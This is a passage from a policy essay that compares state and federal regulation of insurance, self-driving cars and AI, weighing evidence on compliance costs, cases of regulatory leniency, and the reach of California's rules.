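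Much of the disagreement was about fingerprints, which California used to search for applicants' criminal records. It refused to exempt agents from other states, and its regulators said an exemption would weaken consumer protection (Hillman 2002, *State Insurance Regulation*). California later gave GAO examples of what the checks had found. They included undisclosed convictions for forgery and grand theft, but also a fight in a public place 13 years before the application. The examples do not show how often the checks kept out someone who would have cheated customers, but they were a reason to consider raising the common standard. By March 2009 only 17 states ran full fingerprint checks, partly because industry groups opposed them and legislatures had not given regulators access to the necessary records.

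The threat produced quick agreement, but on a standard that some large states considered too low. It did not produce policy learning, because legislatures adopted the model law to keep their authority and had no results to study. Congress passed a law to create the national licensing body anyway in 2015, but the body had still not begun work several years later.

### What does dealing with many regulators cost?

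Because of a federal exception, insurance offers some of the best evidence on the cost of fragmented regulation. Congress lets businesses in the same field form their own liability insurer, called a risk retention group. The group can operate nationwide while being regulated mainly by one state, whereas an ordinary insurer is regulated by every state where it is licensed. Tyler Leverty, then a finance professor at the University of Iowa, compared 147 of these groups that operated in several states with 85 ordinary insurers selling the same kind of coverage.

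The ordinary insurers spent an average of about $9 million a year complying with regulation, while the groups spent $2.9 million, according to University of Iowa's *UI research* (2012). Entering another state cost an ordinary insurer $74,500. Part of the gap may reflect other differences between the two kinds of company, such as size. After adjusting for such differences, Leverty estimated that multiple regulators raised an insurer's expenses relative to its premiums by 26 percent. Leverty found no difference between the two kinds among companies that operated in only one state, which makes it more likely that the additional regulators explain the gap.

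The university's announcement confused insurers' expenses with their prices when it said that consumers pay up to 31 percent more for insurance. Most of a premium usually goes toward claims. Leverty said in Insurance Journal's *The Cost of Duplicate Regulation* (2012) that expenses are perhaps 30 or 40 percent of premiums. If an insurer with one regulator spends 30 cents of each premium dollar on expenses, a 26 percent increase adds about 8 cents, which is still a substantial cost if customers pay it.

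Leverty also cautioned that the study measured only the costs of state regulation, not its benefits. GAO found that single-state regulation, together with widely varying state practices, had increased the risk of insolvency among risk retention groups, the study's comparison group. Some of the groups' savings may therefore have come from weaker supervision as well as from less duplication.

Strict rules cost money even without duplication. Some states require regulators to approve a policy's wording before an insurer can use it. *Policy Form and Rate Regulation in the Property-Liability Insurance Market* (Liu, 2019) used differences in the strictness of wording rules across states, years and types of insurance to estimate how a company's expenses changed as more of its business came under strict rules. The strict rules added about 3.1 percent to general expenses, or $1.8 billion a year across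 the industry. Only companies with less than $5 million a year in premiums for a type of insurance showed the effect. A large insurer can spread the cost of a legal review over many more policies.

A single federal rule would not necessarily save that $1.8 billion, because it could be just as strict. How much uniform rules save depends on how much work companies repeat from state to state. Liu cites an earlier study by Grace and Klein that found higher expenses at insurers licensed in more states, but no significant effect on expenses from doing more business in restrictive states. Technology can reduce some of the repetition without changing the rules. When states made insurers use a shared electronic filing system, the companies most affected saved 4.8 percent of their general expenses.

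Insurers also have to wait for approval. In a 2002 study that Liu also cites, Butler used 1999 records from one national commercial insurer and found longer gaps between filing a policy and selling it in states that regulated the wording strictly. Life insurers objected to such delays because they were competing for savers with banks and investment firms, which could get a product approved by a single regulator. A delay can protect customers if the regulator catches a misleading policy, but Butler's measure doesn't separate those delays from ones that serve no purpose.

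The states tried to speed up approval themselves. In May 2001, ten of them began a joint trial for three kinds of life and health insurance. They aimed to decide within 30 days on any product that met a common standard, and within 60 days if it needed checking against individual states' additional rules. Insurers submitted only two products. They told the NAIC that too many of these additional rules remained, and the largest states had the most.

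The NAIC then designed a compact, a binding agreement under which states give some of their approval power to a joint commission. The commission began reviewing products in 2007, and its approvals apply in every member state. In this case, state regulators learned from a policy experiment: they ran a small trial, found out why companies avoided it and changed the design. California, Florida and New York still preferred their own reviews.

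### Competition to be lenient

State regulation can also be too lenient. An insurer's home state does most of the financial supervision, and a state that attracts insurers gains jobs and fees. If its regulator is lenient, much of the risk falls on policyholders elsewhere. States may therefore compete for companies by relaxing their rules.

Life insurers' use of reinsurance is the best-documented example. Reinsurance is insurance that one insurer buys from another, normally an independent company, to spread risk. But an insurer can also buy it from an affiliate with the same owner. Suppose State A requires an insurer to hold $100 million in safe assets against its promises to customers. The insurer transfers $25 million of those promises to an affiliate in State B, which lets the affiliate hold $15 million in safe assets and cover the rest with a guarantee from their parent company. The group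 has freed $10 million but still owes as much as before, and the original insurer must pay if the affiliate cannot.

*Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2016) found that American life insurers' liabilities in such lightly regulated affiliates grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. The insurers that used these affiliates had about half the market, and they transferred 25 cents of every dollar they insured to them in 2012, up from 2 cents in 2002. When Koijen and Yogo adjusted the insurers' accounts to include the affiliates' risks, risk-based capital fell by 53 percentage points and the estimated probability of default rose by a factor of 3.5.

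The growth followed stricter state rules around 2000 on how much insurers had to set aside for some life insurance policies. Many insurers thought the new amounts were excessive. If they were right, some of the transfers made up for a bad rule. Koijen and Yogo accept that the practice could make life insurance cheaper, but customers could not easily see that they were getting a cheaper policy from a riskier company.

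A national regulator would not necessarily have prevented this. According to Retirement Income Journal's *Shedding Light on Shadow Reinsurance*, some of the affiliates were in South Carolina and Vermont, but others were in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. The states themselves tightened the rules in 2014 by limiting what insurers could count as backing for new transfers of this kind.

The same worry returned in 2026. Two life insurers under common control disclosed that they should have labeled more than $20 billion of loans as affiliated, meaning that the borrowers had ties to the insurers. Federal prosecutors were investigating. Marc Rowan, head of the investment firm Apollo, criticized Delaware's regulators for missing the problem and warned that states might loosen their rules to attract insurers. Rowan has a stake in the matter because Apollo owns a competing life insurer. In reply to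 questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the NAIC described its recent changes as the state system "adapting prudential standards as markets evolve", according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). The NAIC has made real reforms, including a stricter definition of a bond and a new power to challenge private credit ratings. But a common standard does not help much if an insurer's home state fails to check its accounts.

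### Would a federal regulator do better?

Since the 1990s, many large insurers have asked for an optional federal charter, which would let a company choose a national regulator, much as a bank can, or stay under the states. The National Insurance Act of 2007 would have created this choice, but Congress did not pass it. The case for a federal charter is strongest for life insurance, where companies gain little from having each state review the same product separately, because customers can keep their policies when they move to another state and the risk of death does not depend much on state law.

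States reply that other insurance is more local. A regulator in Florida needs to understand hurricanes, one in California needs to understand earthquakes, and liability insurance has to fit each state's rules on who can sue and for how much. An optional charter could also make regulators compete more on leniency, because insurers could threaten to leave the stricter one.

Defenders of state regulation also cite insurers' record in the financial crisis. R Street Institute's *2024 Insurance Regulation Report Card* (2024) reports 17 insurer failures in 2010, compared with 157 bank failures. The gap is smaller as a proportion of each industry. About 2 percent of the nearly 8,000 US banks failed that year, while R Street's count of 2,656 property and casualty insurers would put the insurer failure rate at about 0.6 percent. Banks are also inherently more fragile, since depositors can all ask for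 their money at once. The figures show that state supervision did not produce a wave of insurer failures, but they do not show that it was better than federal supervision.

People on both sides of the debate over state insurance regulation cite the near-collapse of American International Group (AIG) in September 2008. AIG was one of the world's largest insurers, and the federal government rescued it with commitments that eventually reached about $182 billion. Its largest problem was a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which had promised to cover losses on mortgage investments. State insurance commissioners did not regulate that subsidiary. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision supervised the parent company but failed to appreciate the danger.

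But AIG's life insurers, which the states did regulate, added to the crisis. They lent out securities in exchange for cash and put much of the cash into mortgage investments. When borrowers returned the securities for their cash, AIG could not sell those investments without large losses. In November 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York authorized up to $22.5 billion to buy the mortgage investments. Experts still disagree about whether the life insurers would have survived without the rescue.

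AIG's troubles point to a gap between regulators, since no agency was effectively watching how trouble in one part of the group could spread to the rest. They are weak evidence for replacing state regulators with a federal one, because a federal agency missed the larger risk. In 2010 Congress created a Federal Insurance Office to monitor the industry, but gave it no general power to regulate insurers.

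### Rules for insurers' use of AI

Insurers use AI to set prices, decide whom to cover, assess claims and look for fraud. States already prohibited unfair discrimination in insurance, but a model can discriminate without using race if it relies on data closely correlated with race, such as where people live or shop.

Colorado passed the first broad state law on the problem in 2021. It bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other listed traits. Insurers must have a way to check whether their systems do this and report to the state. The state's insurance regulator applied the law to life insurance first, in 2023, and extended its rules to car and health insurance in 2025.

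The NAIC took a lighter approach. Its December 2023 model bulletin tells insurers that existing insurance laws apply to decisions they make with AI, and asks them for a written program for managing the risks, including those from systems they buy. A commissioner can usually issue a bulletin without waiting for the legislature. By early 2026, 23 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*). The bulletin is easier to adopt than a law like Colorado's, partly because it mostly explains existing duties rather than adding new ones. New York's financial regulator issued its own guidance to insurers, and the state later chose that regulator to oversee frontier AI developers.

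In March 2026, regulators in twelve states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing a common set of questions for examining insurers' AI. Examiners can start with a company's general use of AI and then ask about its controls, its riskiest systems and the data behind them. According to NAIC (2026), the states used the questions in financial examinations, reviews of how insurers treat customers and general inquiries, and compared what they learned. The organizers kept the questions broad so that they could use feedback to remove the less useful ones. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reported that company surveys were due to continue until September 30 and that the organizers expected to open the revised questions for 30 days of public comment that month.

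Unlike most new state rules, this trial included a plan for using the results before other states adopted the tool. It can show whether companies understand the questions, how long they take to answer and whether examiners find the answers useful. But the 12 states volunteered, so they may have more interest or expertise in AI than other states. The trial also tests the examination, not the bulletin or Colorado's law. To find out whether the bulletin or the law makes insurance fairer, regulators would need to compare prices and claim denials for similar customers, before and after the rules, in states with and without them.

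## What happened when states set the rules for self-driving cars?

Congress chose to leave insurance regulation to the states, but states took the lead on self-driving cars because the federal and state governments had already divided the regulation of driving between them. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and can make manufacturers recall defective ones. States license drivers, write traffic laws, register cars and require insurance.

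In a self-driving car, the software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. If the car runs a red light, a state could call that a traffic violation and NHTSA could call it a defect. California's first draft rules for driverless cars, in December 2015, would have banned cars without a steering wheel or pedals. After NHTSA published its own policy in 2016, the state revised the draft to focus on testing, licensing, registration and traffic law, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported. The federal government has since moved toward regulating driving itself, and by July 2026 it was working on requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

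### Nevada, California and Arizona

In 2011 Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars, after lobbying by Google, which was developing them. Florida and California followed in 2012. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) counted 18 states that had authorized testing on public roads.

California permits self-driving cars in stages. Since 2014 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits to test with a human driver ready to take over. In April 2018 it added permits for testing without a driver and for deployment, meaning use by the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and six to test without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April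 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, directed state agencies in a 2015 executive order to support testing of self-driving cars. Companies needed no special permit and did not have to report how their tests were going. A second order, in March 2018, allowed cars with nobody at the wheel if the company certified that the cars could obey traffic laws and stop safely when something failed.

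### Why takeovers were a poor measure of safety

California made companies with testing permits report each year how many miles they had driven and how often the self-driving system disengaged, either because it failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. The state published the figures, and journalists used them to rank companies.

Suppose two companies with equally good software each drive 10,000 miles. The first tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, which they do 50 times. The second tests on quiet suburban streets and tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 5 times. The second company looks ten times better on takeovers per mile, even though its drivers may be taking more risks.

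Collision reports were more useful. The Assembly paper cites research showing that 58 percent of the self-driving car crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. One possible cause was that the cars braked too suddenly for the drivers behind them. NHTSA investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over sudden braking and closed the case after Cruise updated its software.

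The state's reporting rules also had a large gap, because they applied only to testing. A company with a deployment permit did not have to report takeovers or crashes to the DMV, though it still had to report crashes to NHTSA. When driverless cars got stuck in traffic lanes, the DMV found out from social media and the news.

California's DMV replaced the takeover reports in April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency agreed with companies that the figures included voluntary and routine takeovers. Companies now report system failures, total miles, and each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. These duties continue after testing ends. During tests, companies must also report hard braking. The industry had asked the DMV to drop the old measure, but its reporting duties did not get lighter.

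### The death in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person sat behind the wheel. California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the company.

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The car's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The test driver was watching a video on a phone.

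Uber stopped testing immediately, and Ducey suspended its permission to test eight days after the crash. Until then Arizona had known little about Uber's performance. Company documents obtained by The New York Times showed that Uber was struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had reported about 5,600 miles between takeovers in California. These figures are a poor measure of safety, and the two companies may have counted differently, but such a large gap would have given officials a reason to ask whether Uber was far behind.

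The safety board criticized Arizona's oversight and recommended that the state require a safety plan before testing. Arizona kept relying on companies' own certifications, and its legislature wrote that approach into law in 2021. California began offering permits for driverless testing two weeks after the crash, but the DMV had finished writing the permit rules before it happened.

### Cruise in San Francisco

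California had more warning about Cruise, which General Motors owned. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority told the Public Utilities Commission that driverless cars were blocking streets and prompting 911 calls. The commission still approved round-the-clock paid service for Cruise and Waymo that August. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV had no formal power short of suspending or revoking a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

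On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it video only up to the initial stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this account but later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

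California took 22 days to act, compared with Arizona's eight, even though California required permits and reports. Arizona was responding to a death, and police had released video of the crash within days. In California, the company controlled the most important evidence.

The permit mattered more afterward, because Cruise needed California's approval to return and never regained permission to operate there without a driver. It also stopped its driverless cars in other states, although those states had not ordered it to. General Motors ended funding for the robotaxi service in late 2024.

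California then gave the DMV the power to limit a company's fleet size, hours or operating area. Previously, the DMV had needed Cruise to accept such limits voluntarily. In response to San Francisco's complaints, a 2024 law required an emergency phone line and let emergency officials order cars to avoid an area. Under the 2026 rules, a company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct its cars to leave a closed area within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

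During a blackout in December 2025, before these changes took effect, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in San Francisco. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The phone requirement took effect the following July. Police can also now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, but the California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no specified penalty.

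Other governments have moved in the same direction. Texas had let companies operate without a permit, but in 2025 it passed a law requiring state authorization for commercial driverless service. Cruise had caused traffic problems in Austin too, so Texas may have been responding to its own experience rather than California's. In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, introduced a bill to set national standards for driverless cars at emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). California had already developed this kind of rule after problems on its own streets.

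### A national record of crashes

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. The order gave the federal government data on crashes in states such as Arizona that had not asked companies for that data.

That October, a crash in California showed how state and federal regulators could work together. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit for driverless testing. NHTSA traced the crash to small rounding errors that had made the self-driving system shut down less than 2.5 seconds before impact. Pony.ai corrected the software and recalled the three affected cars.

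By June 2026, companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the California State Assembly. These totals do not show which state is safer, because NHTSA does not collect the miles driven in each state under its order. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the types of crashes that self-driving cars and human drivers have, but that method cannot show how often either group crashes. Incident reports on AI models will have the same problem if nobody records how much people use the models.

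California's new rules require companies to report mileage as well as crashes. The rules adopt NHTSA's reporting format and keep the reporting requirement even if the federal government drops its own. California and the federal government have each built on the other's work, as they did with car emissions.

### Are driverless cars safer because of state rules?

Most of the evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes two studies that compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers.

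| What the study counted | Waymo miles | Comparison group | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to police | 7.1 million | Human drivers, adjusted for road and vehicle type | 55% lower |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | Human drivers, adjusted for road and vehicle type | 80% lower |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | All drivers / drivers of newer cars | 88% / 86% lower |
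| Insurance claims for injury | 25.3 million | All drivers / drivers of newer cars | 92% / 90% lower |

Waymo employees helped write both studies, but the results agree across police reports and insurance claims. The comparison with newer cars also makes it unlikely that modern safety equipment explains the difference.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Crashes on American roads kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so average driving would lead to about two deaths over the distance Waymo covered, too few to compare Waymo reliably with human drivers.

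Neither study tests whether state rules made Waymo safer. The insurance study combines San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo needed permits, with Phoenix and Austin, where it did not need comparable ones at the time. A low crash rate across all four cities could be due to Waymo's engineering alone. Researchers could compare Waymo's record in California and Arizona after adjusting for differences in streets and traffic, but a careful company might behave similarly under either state's rules. The permits probably matter more for companies that would otherwise remove the human driver too soon, and if the permits work, those companies will have no driverless record to study.

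### Where federal legislation stands

The House passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but the Senate did not. The main current proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of these cars, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It would require a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, called a safety case. It would also preempt state laws on self-driving cars and allow manufacturers to leave out steering wheels, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported.

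A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12–11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had sponsored it with a Republican, withdrew her support and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The bill would let states keep their powers over traffic, registration and insurance but would bar some state crash-reporting requirements, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. That could undermine California's plan to keep collecting crash reports if NHTSA stops.

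A separate framework for driverless trucks has had more support. A House committee approved it 62–2 in May as part of a transportation bill. Companies would have to show that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*), and existing federal preemption of state truck safety laws would also cover driverless trucks. But the full House had not voted on the bill by November 6, and Davis considered a vote unlikely before the new Congress begins in January (2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). As of early December, states still set most of the rules for operating self-driving cars.

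### Learning from other states, or choosing the easier one?

Mallinson and colleagues examined state laws on self-driving cars passed from 2010 to 2023 and found that northeastern states were more cautious, while southern states such as Texas and Florida were more permissive. The study describes these differences but does not test whether states copied one another. The researchers also note that companies can settle in a state with favorable rules and then press other states to adopt similar rules.

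Companies sometimes chose states with looser rules. Uber went to Arizona after California enforced its permit rule, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix before it did so in San Francisco. California banned driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds until April 2026, so companies developed driverless heavy trucks in Texas and other states.

California now requires a company to drive a heavy truck 500,000 miles with a human driver before testing without one, but up to 400,000 of those miles can come from other states if the roads and conditions are comparable. This lets California benefit from tests it was unwilling to host, though residents of other states bore the early risk.

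Strict rules did not keep robotaxis out of California. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month there. Companies probably accepted the permit requirements because the state's market is so large, as carmakers had with its emissions rules. They might have left a small state with the same requirements.

The permits also let California suspend one company without banning all driverless cars. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco after the state suspended Cruise, and it could not have built its later record if officials had responded to the October crash with a general ban. Mandatory reporting took longer to become useful. California collected takeover figures for more than a decade before replacing them, and it has only begun to gather the mileage and failure data that would let other states judge its rules.

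## What do differing state rules cost, and when does one state's rule bind everyone?

A company that disliked California's rules on driverless trucks could develop its trucks in Texas. A company that sells the same product in every state has less choice, and it may object to state laws for three reasons. The laws may duplicate work, as when each state requires its own version of a similar audit or notice. They may also conflict, so that obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Finally, the company may object that one large state is setting policy for the whole country.

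Business groups often treat these complaints as one. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, criticize a "growing patchwork" of state AI laws but also say that companies operating nationwide have to follow the most restrictive state. Both can happen, but not with the same requirement. If every company follows California's rule everywhere, the country has one rule rather than a patchwork, and the remaining objections are to what the rule says or to California having written it.

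The remedies differ too. States can reduce duplication by accepting one another's paperwork, as they did with insurance agents' licenses. But neither that nor a federal law copying California's rule would help someone who thinks the rule is bad policy.

Contradictory state rules are the most serious problem for a company, but clear examples are hard to find. In the classic example, Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks in the 1950s and Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally serve both states without changing its equipment. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Most differences are milder, because a company can satisfy both states by following the stricter rule. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that conflicting AI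 laws could force developers to pick one state and leave another, but the paper does not name two laws that conflict in this way.

### How much does another state's law add?

A simple model shows what duplication depends on. Suppose complying with one state's law costs F, and a company can reuse a share s of that work for each additional state. Complying with N states' laws then costs:

F × (1 + (N − 1) × (1 − s))

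As an illustration, if complying with the first state's rules costs a company $2 million and 80 percent of that work carries over to other states, each additional state costs $400,000. If only 20 percent carries over, each costs $1.6 million.

| Number of states with a law | Total cost if 80% of the work carries over | Total cost if 20% carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.8 million | $5.2 million |
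| 50 | $21.6 million | $80.4 million |

The number of laws is therefore a poor guide to cost unless one also knows how much they overlap. In the model, a company would still have to spend $2 million to comply with an equally demanding federal law, so replacing three similar state laws with that law would save the company $800,000, not the full $2.8 million.

The model leaves out some costs. A company may not know what a new law means until a court interprets it, and it may delay a product while its lawyers review the law. The model also assumes all the laws are equally demanding and overlap to the same degree.

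State privacy laws overlap a great deal because nearly all of them follow the text of Virginia's law. ACLU and CNTR (2026), a civil liberties group and a Brown University research center, examined 1,804 state and federal AI bills and found that they also often reuse one another's language. But similar wording does not save a company all the legal work, since a lawyer still has to read each law to find the differences.

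Counting bills overstates the problem. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which only 131 had become law as of its July data update. New York accounted for 131 of the bills and 5 of the laws.

### The trillion-dollar estimate

*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) gives the best-known figure for the cost of differing state laws. It estimates that if all 50 states passed privacy laws, businesses would pay more than $1 trillion over ten years because of laws in states other than their own. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that receives money from technology companies and wants Congress to override state privacy laws.

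Castro and colleagues listed 15 kinds of privacy restriction that states had passed since 2003 and gave each state a score for each year. The score counted a state's own restrictions in full and other states' restrictions in proportion to those states' share of national retail, finance and advertising. The researchers then multiplied the score by a measure of each industry's software spending per worker, because they expected privacy laws to hurt data-heavy industries more.

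They then compared these scores with industry profits in each state and concluded that each additional restriction reduced profits by about 0.39 percent. California's privacy act added 10 restrictions, so they estimated that it cost businesses in the state 3.9 percent of their $1.19 trillion in profits, or $46 billion a year.

To project the cost of 50 laws, they assumed that states would pass privacy acts about as quickly as they had passed breach-notification laws. They gave each future law a strictness score of 10, 4 or 2. The projected out-of-state cost was $98 billion a year after five years and $112 billion after fifteen.

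The 0.39 percent figure is doubtful. The researchers adjusted for the size of each state's economy, for national changes from year to year and for differences between industries, but not for lasting differences between states. If Californian companies earned less relative to the size of the state's economy because wages there were high, that shortfall could appear in the estimate as an effect of the privacy act. Even if the relationship is causal, the study's standard error implies that the act's cost within California could be anywhere from about $20 billion to $73 billion.

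The study also cannot measure duplication. It adds up restrictions without discounting for overlap, so a right to delete data counts again each time another state passes it. This amounts to setting s to zero in the model above. A later ITIF report, *The State of Privacy* (Johnson 2026), finds meaningful differences between the state laws but says that the vast majority share common provisions.

An out-of-state cost is also not necessarily a duplicate cost. If Californians opt out of targeted advertising, an Ohio retailer may lose sales, and would lose them even if California had the only privacy law in the country. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate compliance spending from other losses.

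The biggest problem is that the model does not include a federal law, which would have costs of its own. ITIF's press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion* (2022), nevertheless presents the whole amount as the extra cost of having no federal law. ITIF (2019) had estimated that one strict federal privacy law would cost $122 billion a year, more than the out-of-state cost of 50 state laws. About 85 percent of that came from reduced access to data and less effective advertising, and only $2.7 billion came from duplicative enforcement.

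The two studies use different methods, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. Still, the 2019 figures suggest that the strictness of a privacy law affects its cost much more than the number of governments involved. ITIF wants a federal law that generally lets companies use data unless people opt out, so much of the saving it expects would probably come from weaker rules rather than uniform ones. Neither estimate subtracts the value of privacy to the people the laws protect.

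### Are the estimates for AI laws any better?

Most of the recent estimates for AI come from groups that want Congress to preempt state laws, and they assume much of what they are supposed to show. CCIA says preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035. It gets $561 billion of this from a University of Pennsylvania projection that AI will raise national output by 1.5 percent by 2035. CCIA credits the entire gain to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to output if states could regulate it. If state laws prevented a tenth of the gain, the same arithmetic would give $56 billion.

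The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, estimates that strict AI rules would cost the state $38 billion a year. It assumed that the rules would make businesses 1 percent less efficient and reduce workers' productivity, then used an economic model to calculate the effects on output and jobs. Because the institute assumed these losses, its estimate doesn't show whether AI laws would cause them.

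Crenshaw and Richards started from another group's projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would reduce productivity there by 1 percent. Applying that loss to the whole country, they calculated that the United States could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. This figure estimates the effect of one strict rule applied everywhere. A federal law identical to Colorado's would cause the same losses, so the figure is no evidence for uniformity.

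Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. The App Association (2025), a trade group for app makers, attributes a nearly identical figure to an EU-funded study of how much regulation adds to the cost of building one. Both figures estimate the cost of regulation itself, not the added cost of rules that differ by state. The App Association told S&P Global that the full economic impact of differing state AI laws "remains uncertain".

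However, official estimates could be too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, prompted three AI chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that new rules would take. The resulting cost estimates were much higher than the government's. They are weak evidence of what companies spend, but the official figures were also forecasts. Nobody has yet compared the actual expenses of similar companies with one AI regulator and with many, as Leverty did for insurance.

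### Small companies and frontier developers

A small company pays not much less for a legal review than a large one does. The $2.8 million in the three-state example would be 56 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 million a year, but 0.56 percent for one that takes in $500 million.

Fortune cites Harvard Kennedy School researchers who calculated that tripling a startup's fixed compliance costs would turn a 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. If revenue stays the same, this result requires that the startup was already spending 10 percent of its revenue on compliance. Some companies may be in that position, but if the startup had been spending 1 percent, its margin would fall only to 11 percent.

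State frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem by leaving small companies out. California designed its 2025 law, SB 53, to cover the largest developers while sparing smaller ones, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the law applies to only a handful of companies, though some critics worry that companies will stay just below its computing or revenue thresholds. A startup that builds on another company's model could still be affected indirectly if the law led the developer to raise prices or delay a release.

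Surveys of small businesses are therefore poor evidence against the frontier laws. For example, the Chamber's figure of nearly $16,000 a year per small business concerns California's privacy, cybersecurity and automated-decision rules. The privacy group EPIC argues in *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* (2025) that huge corporations already handle different state tax and environmental laws. That is a good reply to a frontier developer that objects to differing state rules, but not to a company with ten employees that does.

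### The California effect

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel used the term *California effect* for the way a large market's strict rules can spread to other places. The name comes from California's car emission standards.

The effect requires a market valuable enough that companies would rather comply than leave, and a government able to enforce its rule. Companies will follow the rule everywhere without other governments adopting it only if making a single version is also cheaper than making a separate one for the strict market.

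Evidence from international trade supports the idea. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found a pattern consistent with it in developing countries that export cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission standards. Greenhill and coauthors found that a country's labor rights record depended on how well its trading partners protected workers, rather than on how much it traded overall.

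The effect is weaker when a company can easily treat one state differently. The Illinois biometric law, for example, has not removed face recognition from Nest cameras in Indiana.

A frontier model is harder to adapt. Training takes months and produces one model, which the developer then offers across the country. If California required a change in training, a developer would be unlikely to train a second model for the other 49 states. Leaving California would also be difficult, because most major AI companies operate there and the state has many customers. In *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026), Axios expects companies to treat the state's AI rules as a de facto national standard.

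This applies to some AI rules more than others. When a developer publishes a safety document for California, readers in Ohio can read it too at no extra cost. But the developer can send an incident report to California alone, or show a notice only to users there. Rules that require changes to the model itself are the most likely to bind everyone.

### The objection that other states have no say

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, thinks such rules exceed a state's authority. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, he argues that because a model's training cannot vary by state, New York's rules would govern people who cannot vote for New York's legislators. Frazier quotes the sponsor of the New York frontier bill, who said it would "keep everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe", and treats this as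 an admission that the state was trying to regulate beyond its borders.

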